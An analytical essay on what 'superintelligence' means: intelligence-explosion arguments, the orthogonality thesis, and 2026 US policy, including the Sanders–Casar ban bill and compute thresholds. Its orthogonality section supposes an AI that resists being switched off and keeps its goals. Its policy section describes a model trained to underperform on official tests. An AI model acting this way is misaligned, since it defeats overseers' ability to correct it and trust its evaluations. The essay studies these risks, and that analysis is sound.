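Good's ultraintelligent machine is better than people at design by definition, because it surpasses them at every intellectual activity. Under Bostrom's definitions, a machine could be superintelligent because it greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains, yet still be mediocre at AI research, in which case no intelligence explosion would follow. A machine that was brilliant at AI research and poor at everything else might start an explosion without being superintelligent.

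The argument also has a gap, because a machine that is a better designer than any human might still be unable to design something better than itself. Chalmers responds that if people designed the machine, then humans can design machines of its level. A better designer can exceed the best that people can design, and so can design something better than itself. Its successor is a better designer still, so the same reasoning applies again.

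David Chalmers breaks the argument for superintelligence into three claims: there will be AI at the human level, then AI that surpasses the most intelligent human (AI+), then AI far beyond the human level (AI++). The step to AI+ depends on an "extendible" method, one that engineers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible. Copying a brain into a computer might not be either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. Machine learning probably is extendible, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

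The step to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. The reasoning that each machine can design a better one still holds in this case, but there is no intelligence explosion.

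Chalmers thinks the thesis is somewhat plausible. He notes that a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person let Alan Turing design a computer, where the average person would have designed nothing of importance. This is suggestive, but it compares only two people and doesn't show what happens over 49 generations of machines.

A different definition can reverse the conclusion. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) measures a purely logical agent by what it can know. If a designer knows its creation's program and knows that everything the creation holds to be true is true, it can work out everything the creation knows and more. By this measure, no system can design one more intelligent than itself, although several designers working together might. Companies do not build AI under these assumptions, since developers train a model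 without knowing what it will conclude or whether its conclusions will all be correct. Programmers who are only modest chess players have also written chess programs that beat every human.

Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence has a maximum score, so machines' scores could not grow without limit. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter distinguishes an explosion in speed from one in intelligence, and asks whether intelligence is bounded at all. Even a bounded explosion could be harmful, since the maximum could be far above human ability.

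### An explosion without a general measure

Chalmers restates the argument for an intelligence explosion without assuming that intelligence is a single property, because some people deny that it is. His version needs only two specific abilities, which he calls G and H. Systems with more G must be proportionately better at creating systems with more G. H must be something people care about, and a large enough increase in G must always bring some increase in H. If people can create systems with more G than they have, and nothing intervenes, G will explode and H will rise with it.

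G might be programming ability and H some kind of scientific reasoning. Better programmers can presumably write better programming systems, and greater skill at programming may come with greater skill at reasoning. Programming ability would less plausibly raise a system's capacity for happiness, though Chalmers points out that better designers might be better at designing happy systems if they wanted to.

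This is an improvement because it turns a dispute about a word into questions about particular abilities, which may have different answers. The evidence for a general factor in language models makes broad gains more likely, but it comes from the general-purpose systems that companies now build. A program that rewrote itself for many generations might become a very different kind of system, in which programming and other abilities no longer improved together.

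Chalmers describes several possible obstacles to superintelligence. G might fail to amplify itself, or it might not bring the abilities that interest us. A disaster or a shortage of resources might stop progress, or people and machines might choose not to build the next generation. He thinks the most likely obstacle is lack of motivation, which includes deliberate prevention. None of these obstacles depends on a general definition of intelligence.

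### Any level of intelligence, almost any goal

A second argument concerns what a superintelligence would do. In a 2012 paper, Bostrom rejected the common assumption that a sufficiently intelligent machine would necessarily see that destroying humanity is wrong. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence might want only to count grains of sand or to make as many paperclips as possible.

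Bostrom's orthogonality thesis depends on his defining intelligence as, roughly, skill at choosing means to ends. An agent can search for the best plan for any goal, so the quality of its search doesn't determine its goal. Legg and Hutter's definition supports the thesis in the same way, because their agent pursues whatever the environment rewards. The thesis is much less obvious under Bostrom's 1998 definition, which includes "general wisdom", because few people would call someone wise whose only goal in life was to make paperclips.

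The orthogonality thesis is also a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses advocates of the thesis of moving from this modest claim to a much stronger one about the AI that people are likely to build, and so overstating the chance of hostile AI. The complaint is fair wherever someone cites the thesis as evidence that a superintelligence would probably be hostile, because that depends on how developers train it, which the thesis doesn't address. The thesis only removes one reason for assuming that a superintelligence would be safe.

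### One sense of "intelligence" or two?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the usual case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. They set it out like this:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
- Superintelligent AI is therefore an existential risk for humanity.

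They accept both premises only if the claim about control refers to *general* intelligence, the kind humans have and more of it, and the claim about goals refers to *instrumental* intelligence, skill at choosing means to an end. The conclusion then doesn't follow, because the premises use "intelligence" in different senses. Using one sense throughout makes the argument valid, but they argue that this makes one of the premises false.

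If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument, the claim about goals fails. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, and someone brought up to count grains of sand could realize that there are better things to do. A machine that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains should also be able to reflect on its goals and change them.

If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout the argument, Müller and Cannon doubt the claim about control. Existing programs play Go far better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they consider nothing outside the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to look beyond the game and notice, for instance, that it cannot win if somebody switches it off. Müller and Cannon imagine an "AlphaGo+++" that could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but could not think that keeping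 a promise is better than breaking it. They ask why a program that can think so widely would not also consider whether winning at Go is worth it.

Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The machine could think about promises, but if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", it is false that keeping a promise is better, other things being equal. Intelligence helps an agent avoid false beliefs as well as find true ones, so a more intelligent machine would be less likely to accept that claim, just as it would be less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

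He also explains why a machine that reflected on its goal would usually keep it. Suppose a paperclip maximizer wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It can compare the two only by the number of paperclips each would produce, and by that standard switching would nearly always be a mistake. One exception would be if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it found unless the maximizer changed its goal, and offered it 10^17 paperclips for agreeing. The maximizer would then agree, because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

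Häggström's answer to the question about Go seems right. The boundary that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary is set by relevance to the goal. The off switch affects how many games the machine wins, and the morality of promises usually doesn't. The Go program lacks breadth, which Legg and Hutter's definition requires. A machine can have that breadth, and be very hard to control, without questioning its final goal.

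Häggström's explanation assumes that the machine has a stable final goal. He admits that his reasoning here is somewhat circular and that whether people have final goals is debatable. Someone who doubts that trained AI systems have final goals can accept the orthogonality thesis and still reject the paperclip maximizer as a model of what companies will build. No definition of intelligence can settle whether these systems have such goals, because that depends on how training shapes them.

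He also concedes that the argument would fail if a strong form of moral realism were true, meaning that objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would make it act on them. He is skeptical that all three conditions hold but gives the combination some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it. Even if they did hold, human survival would not be guaranteed. If morality required creating as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might convert everyone into matter that feels pleasure more efficiently.

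Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly. They would not call such a machine a superintelligence, but people worried about the damage have little reason to care about the name, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears.

### The shape of the curve

The same progress can appear as an upward curve on one graph and a straight line on another. People who expect an explosion often point to the curve, and skeptics point to the line. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. A rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and the ratio of two players' basic strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. In the standard formula, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

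Suppose a chess program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 400 points a year. Ignoring draws, its progress looks like this:

| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 2 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The rating rises in a straight line, the odds of winning grow tenfold every year, and the chance of winning levels off. A journalist could truthfully report steady progress, explosive progress or a plateau, depending on which measure they chose.

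The same thing can happen to an explosion that reaches infinity. Many models of self-improving AI assume that the more capable a system is, the faster its capability grows. If *x* is capability and its rate of growth equals *x*², then *x* = 1 ÷ (*T* − *t*), where *t* is the time and *T* is the time when *x* becomes infinite. In the next table, *T* is one year and *x* is the average number of tasks a system attempts for each one it fails, so its success rate is 1 − 1/*x*.

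| Time (years) | Tasks per failure, *x* | Logarithm of *x* (base 10) | Success rate, 1 − 1/*x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 | 99% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 3 | 99.9% |

The last row falls about nine hours before the end of the year, and *x* goes to infinity when the year ends. The success rate rises in a straight line to 100% over the same period. The infinite value means only that the system has stopped making mistakes on one kind of task. Ord uses a similar example, the average time between failures, and warns that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like it. A machine with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kind of tasks METR uses, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

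Some conclusions stay the same under any change of scale that keeps machines in the same order. These include which of two machines ranks higher, the date on which a machine first passes a particular test, and whether some machine is the best that anyone can build.

If a measure of intelligence grows to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm, but a measure with a maximum, such as the success rate, can't grow to infinity. Claims of exponential growth depend even more on the choice of scale, since taking logarithms turns exponential growth into linear growth. It can also turn faster-than-exponential growth into exponential or slower growth.

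The choice of scale affects the proportionality thesis. A steady gain of 10% per generation becomes a steady addition on a logarithmic scale, so the percentage gains shrink, as they would with diminishing returns. Chalmers recognizes that a rescaled measure can make his argument fail, and he restricts it to measures that match people's intuitive idea of intelligence. But intuition is not precise enough to decide between a scale and its logarithm. Supporters could avoid the problem by describing an event that doesn't depend on the scale, such as a machine doing in a day the research that took the whole field a year.

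Ord shows that the time each round of improvement takes, which he calls the *generation time*, matters more than the size of the improvement. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so capability cannot become infinite by any date, however large the improvements are. It can become infinite only if the rounds shrink toward zero fast enough that their total length is finite. In a model that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985, the researchers are AIs running on the computers they improve, so each doubling of computer speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years.

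If designing and making new hardware always takes at least a month, the first five doublings take just under four years, as before. After that, speed doubles once a month, so growth is only exponential. But monthly doubling still multiplies speed by 4,096 in a year, and Ord himself points out that ruling out infinite speed is little reassurance. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no change in the shape of the curve, society would face a decade's worth of progress every year.

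Ord adds that many recent models describe growth in efficiency, not intelligence. In these models, AI does research as well as a person, and the amount of this work that a given supply of chips can do grows. Ord calls this a labor explosion. It would produce something like the million fast engineers, which may be a superintelligence in Bostrom's speed or collective sense but not in the quality sense. Forecasts from these models are therefore weak evidence about when a machine will think of things no human could, although enough AI researchers might bring that date closer.

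### Can a mind explode on its own?

François Chollet rejected the idea in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment, other people and a culture as well as a brain. A human brain in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea might not survive more than a few days. He attributed most of what people can do to books, tools and institutions built up over thousands of years. He compared improving only the brain to trying to raise a factory's output by speeding up the conveyor belt.

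He also pointed to science as a system that already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. In his view it has not exploded. The number of researchers has grown exponentially while progress has been roughly linear, because each new discovery is harder to make.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied the same year. He agreed that no mind could do well in every conceivable universe, but argued that the actual universe has regularities that a mind can learn and use in unfamiliar places. Human brains did not evolve for the Moon, yet astronauts could function there because past experience remained a good guide. He thought comparing humans with other primates was more informative than comparing humans with each other, because a somewhat different brain gave humans advantages in an enormous range of environments.

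Chollet and Yudkowsky were partly using different definitions of intelligence. Chollet meant the ability to do things in a particular setting, which depends on the setting. Yudkowsky meant something closer to Legg and Hutter's ability to succeed across many settings, restricted to a world with learnable patterns. Both can be right under their own definitions. A human brain in an octopus's body couldn't use most of its abilities, but it is still better than a chimpanzee's brain in most places where humans or chimpanzees could live.

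They did disagree about whether the surroundings would hold back a machine that kept improving. Chollet's example of linear progress in science is weaker than it looks, because whether progress looks linear depends on how one measures it. A count of major discoveries gives a different curve from a count of what people can now do with them. The researchers' brains also stayed much the same throughout, whereas in an intelligence explosion the researchers would improve. Unlike the brain in the octopus, an AI would start out connected to civilization, since language models learn from much of what civilization has written down and companies give them computers to work with.

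The conveyor belt is a better argument, because a machine that thinks a thousand times as fast still has to wait for a chip factory, a clinical trial or a growing season, and some generation times can't be shorter than these delays. How much the delays matter depends on what the machine is trying to improve. It could rewrite its own software within seconds, but Ord expects the gains from such quick changes to run out if everything else stays the same. Replacing the machines that make the most advanced chips can take decades.

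## Superintelligence as a term in law and policy

In September 2026, American politicians began using the word "superintelligence" in two incompatible ways. President Trump made it the government's new name for all artificial intelligence, while Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would make it a crime to build a superintelligence. Definitions that rely on vague words like "far" and "greatly" can be adequate for a philosophical argument, but a developer who could go to prison needs to know what those words cover.

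### A new name for the same technology

On September 29 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the change applies to letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory materials. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term.

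Trump had proposed the name at the United Nations a week earlier. He objected that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He then polled his followers on his social network, and 65% of those who voted preferred "super intelligence" to "superior intelligence" (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). The pages he posted online also carry the signatures of six technology executives, including OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

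For now, Super Intelligence (SI) covers whatever U.S. federal law already calls AI. Under 15 U.S.C. § 9401, AI is a machine-based system that, given objectives set by people, can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This definition sets no minimum level of performance, so even a spam filter counts as SI.

"Superintelligence" was already a term of art, according to Croxton (2026) in *'Super Intelligence'*, and Roll Call gives its usual meaning as a theoretical AI that surpasses even AGI. In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. It is unclear from the name alone whether the force is concerned with AI in general or only with machines far beyond the human level. Wiley also warns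 that the terminology in federal documents may diverge from that in the state laws, international standards and company compliance programs that still refer to AI.

Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of SI to Congress and to consider whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. That deadline passed on November 28, and as of early December the White House does not appear to have published a proposal. Keeping the current broad definition would leave the government without a separate word for a machine that greatly exceeds people, while narrowing it would exclude most of what agencies now call SI.

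### A ban based on comparison with people

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and introduced it on September 23. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the act has not become law and that a British bill has a similar aim.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released before introducing the bill, defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if its capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching people across a broad range of tasks is roughly what most researchers mean by AGI, so the first definition would have banned AGI as well.

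The bill as introduced sets a higher standard. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the system must beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, goes much further. It calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be built safely. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's definition.

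| Text | Standard of performance | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | None | Any |
| Sanders and Casar's summary | Match or exceed "human" performance | A broad range |
| Bill as introduced | Exceed "human" performance | Most |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Significantly outperform all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks |

People can sign a public statement without agreeing on exactly what counts as superintelligence, but a criminal law has to be more precise, because American courts can strike one down if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. Under this bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty" (the summary's term).

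A new Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts, would enforce the ban, and a judge and jury would decide any criminal case. They would have to settle whether "human" means an average adult or the best person in each field, and which domains to count. The evidence would presumably be test results with a human baseline, as in DeepMind's plan to compare machines with a sample of adults on ten faculties. A prosecutor could cite faculties on which a model beats most adults, the defense could cite the many freelance projects it fails, and both could be right. OpenAI and Microsoft once planned to leave a similar question to a panel of experts, but unlike a defendant charged under a statute, they could renegotiate the terms of their contract.

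A legal threshold based on human performance is too broad if a court compares machines with an average adult on tests that happen to suit machines. It is too narrow if it excludes a machine that is brilliant at AI research but mediocre at most other things, since such a machine might still start an intelligence explosion. The second part of the definition might cover this machine because it refers directly to the ability to disempower humanity. But nobody can safely test for that ability, so regulators would have to infer it from narrower ones, such as hacking.

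A company could try to stay below the threshold by selling a model without the software, or harness, that brings out its abilities. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far worse on the ARC-AGI-3 games with one harness than with another. The summary's wording on easy modification seems to cover this case, since switching harnesses is easy, but it would not stop a company from training a model to do badly on the official tests.

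Developers also learn what a model can do only after training it. Because the bill bans development as well as deployment, a company could break the law before any test could show that it had. The penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so ignorance might not be a defense for a company that knew it was taking a serious risk. Supporters could reply that this is intended, because a company that cannot predict whether its next model will be superintelligent should not train it.

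### Banning the warning signs

The bill also bans any system that shows a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. There are six, and Reason and Roll Call between them name five:

- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
- circumventing restrictions to hack into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
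- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that systems already in use have them. It quotes the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, who said when they introduced it that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". It also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI helps with the research. It is debatable whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill does not qualify "automate" in this way.

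The objection is right about the wording, and the trait of deceiving humans is an even simpler example. GPT-4.5 passed for human with most judges in the 2025 Turing test, so the bill, read literally, would ban it, along with almost any chatbot that can write a convincing lie on request. The drafters could narrow the trait to deception that nobody asked for.

The bill's sponsors cited these abilities as reasons to act. Sanders argues that if the leaders of AI companies admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. Some employees of leading AI companies agree. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes an OpenAI safety researcher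 who thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

Sanders and Casar also want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model by removing those capabilities. But if they mean to outlaw today's leading models until companies change them, they need to defend that openly, because an argument against building a machine that exceeds people at most things does not by itself justify banning one that can do a single thing on the list.

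Some people who want strict regulation also oppose the bill, because they think it goes too far. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, may be necessary, but considers a permanent, unilateral ban excessive. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

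A list of traits has an advantage over a comparison with people, because it requires no general definition of intelligence. Chalmers restated the argument for an intelligence explosion in terms of particular abilities for the same reason. Specialists could test for each trait separately, but the department would have to decide how much of it is too much, since even a chemistry textbook gives some help to a person designing a weapon. An earlier Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would create an evaluation program under the Secretary of Energy, which could supply some of the evidence.

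A list of dangerous abilities is too narrow if it leaves out one nobody thought of. Companies could also evade it by dividing an ability among several programs. One program might design experiments, a second write the code and a third interpret the results, and the company could argue that none of them automates research. A company might also train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but regulators would then have to find out whether the model still had the ability.

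Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. Reason points out that the current bill uses this phrase once, without defining it. A definition would also need a threshold, because an AI that fixes one bug in the code for training its successor has already helped build better AI.

### Counting the computing power

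Lawmakers can avoid judging a model's abilities by setting a threshold for something easier to measure. The European Union's AI Act uses *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold.

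Sanders and Casar's bill instead uses the same number to pause AI development. Stan reports that work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more would stop at once and resume only when the new department had enough staff and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a federal charter.

A developer can work out before training whether a model will cross a threshold set in training operations. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach 10^25 in about two weeks. An auditor could later check the developer's calculation against records of chips, running times and electricity use. Pachocki's proposed limits on log-perplexity would also replace a judgment about intelligence with a measurement, but developers could only estimate the value before training.

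Training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 (2023) took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, which puts it over the 10^25 threshold, although Hendrycks and colleagues scored it at only 27% on their AGI scale. The threshold can also become too high as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year, a system that takes 8 × 10^25 operations today will take less than 10^25 in two years. Training compute also doesn't count improvements from letting a finished model reason for longer.

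A company could evade the limit by training a small model on the output of a large one. Suppose it uses 5 × 10^25 operations to train a large model, which then writes most of the training text for a small model that needs only 5 × 10^24. The small model is below the limit if only its own training counts. Keep the Future Human, an essay on limiting advanced AI, describes a stricter method that traces back every computation that could have changed a model's output, including the training of any other AI that supplied its data. The small model's total would then include the large one's. But the trace stops wherever a person has significantly changed the data, so a company could pay people to edit the text and claim that their edits were significant.

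### Where GPT-6 Astra would fall

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced his bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that day that Astra could be powerful enough to count as AGI. The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence to include a machine that matches people across a broad range of tasks, so his remark could have been used as evidence against OpenAI.

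Whether Astra meets the definition in the bill as introduced depends on how a court interprets "human" and the domains. The case that it does is strong if "human" means an average adult and the domains are mostly written or mathematical. It is much weaker if the domains include remembering months of work or completing a freelance project unaided. Astra clearly doesn't meet the definition in the Statement on Superintelligence, since it lost about a third of the marks when Epoch AI tested it on work done by Epoch's staff.

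The list of precursor traits would very probably ban Astra, because GPT-4.5 could deceive people and Astra presumably can too. A narrower definition of deception might not cover Astra, but OpenAI would still have to show that it cannot automate AI research or hack into computers, and the sponsors have said that today's models can do both.

The compute threshold is the easiest to apply. Astra almost certainly took more than 10^25 operations to train, so OpenAI has extra duties in Europe and would face a pause under the American bill. GPT-4 is also over the threshold, so regulators can use it to decide which models to examine, but not to identify a superintelligence.
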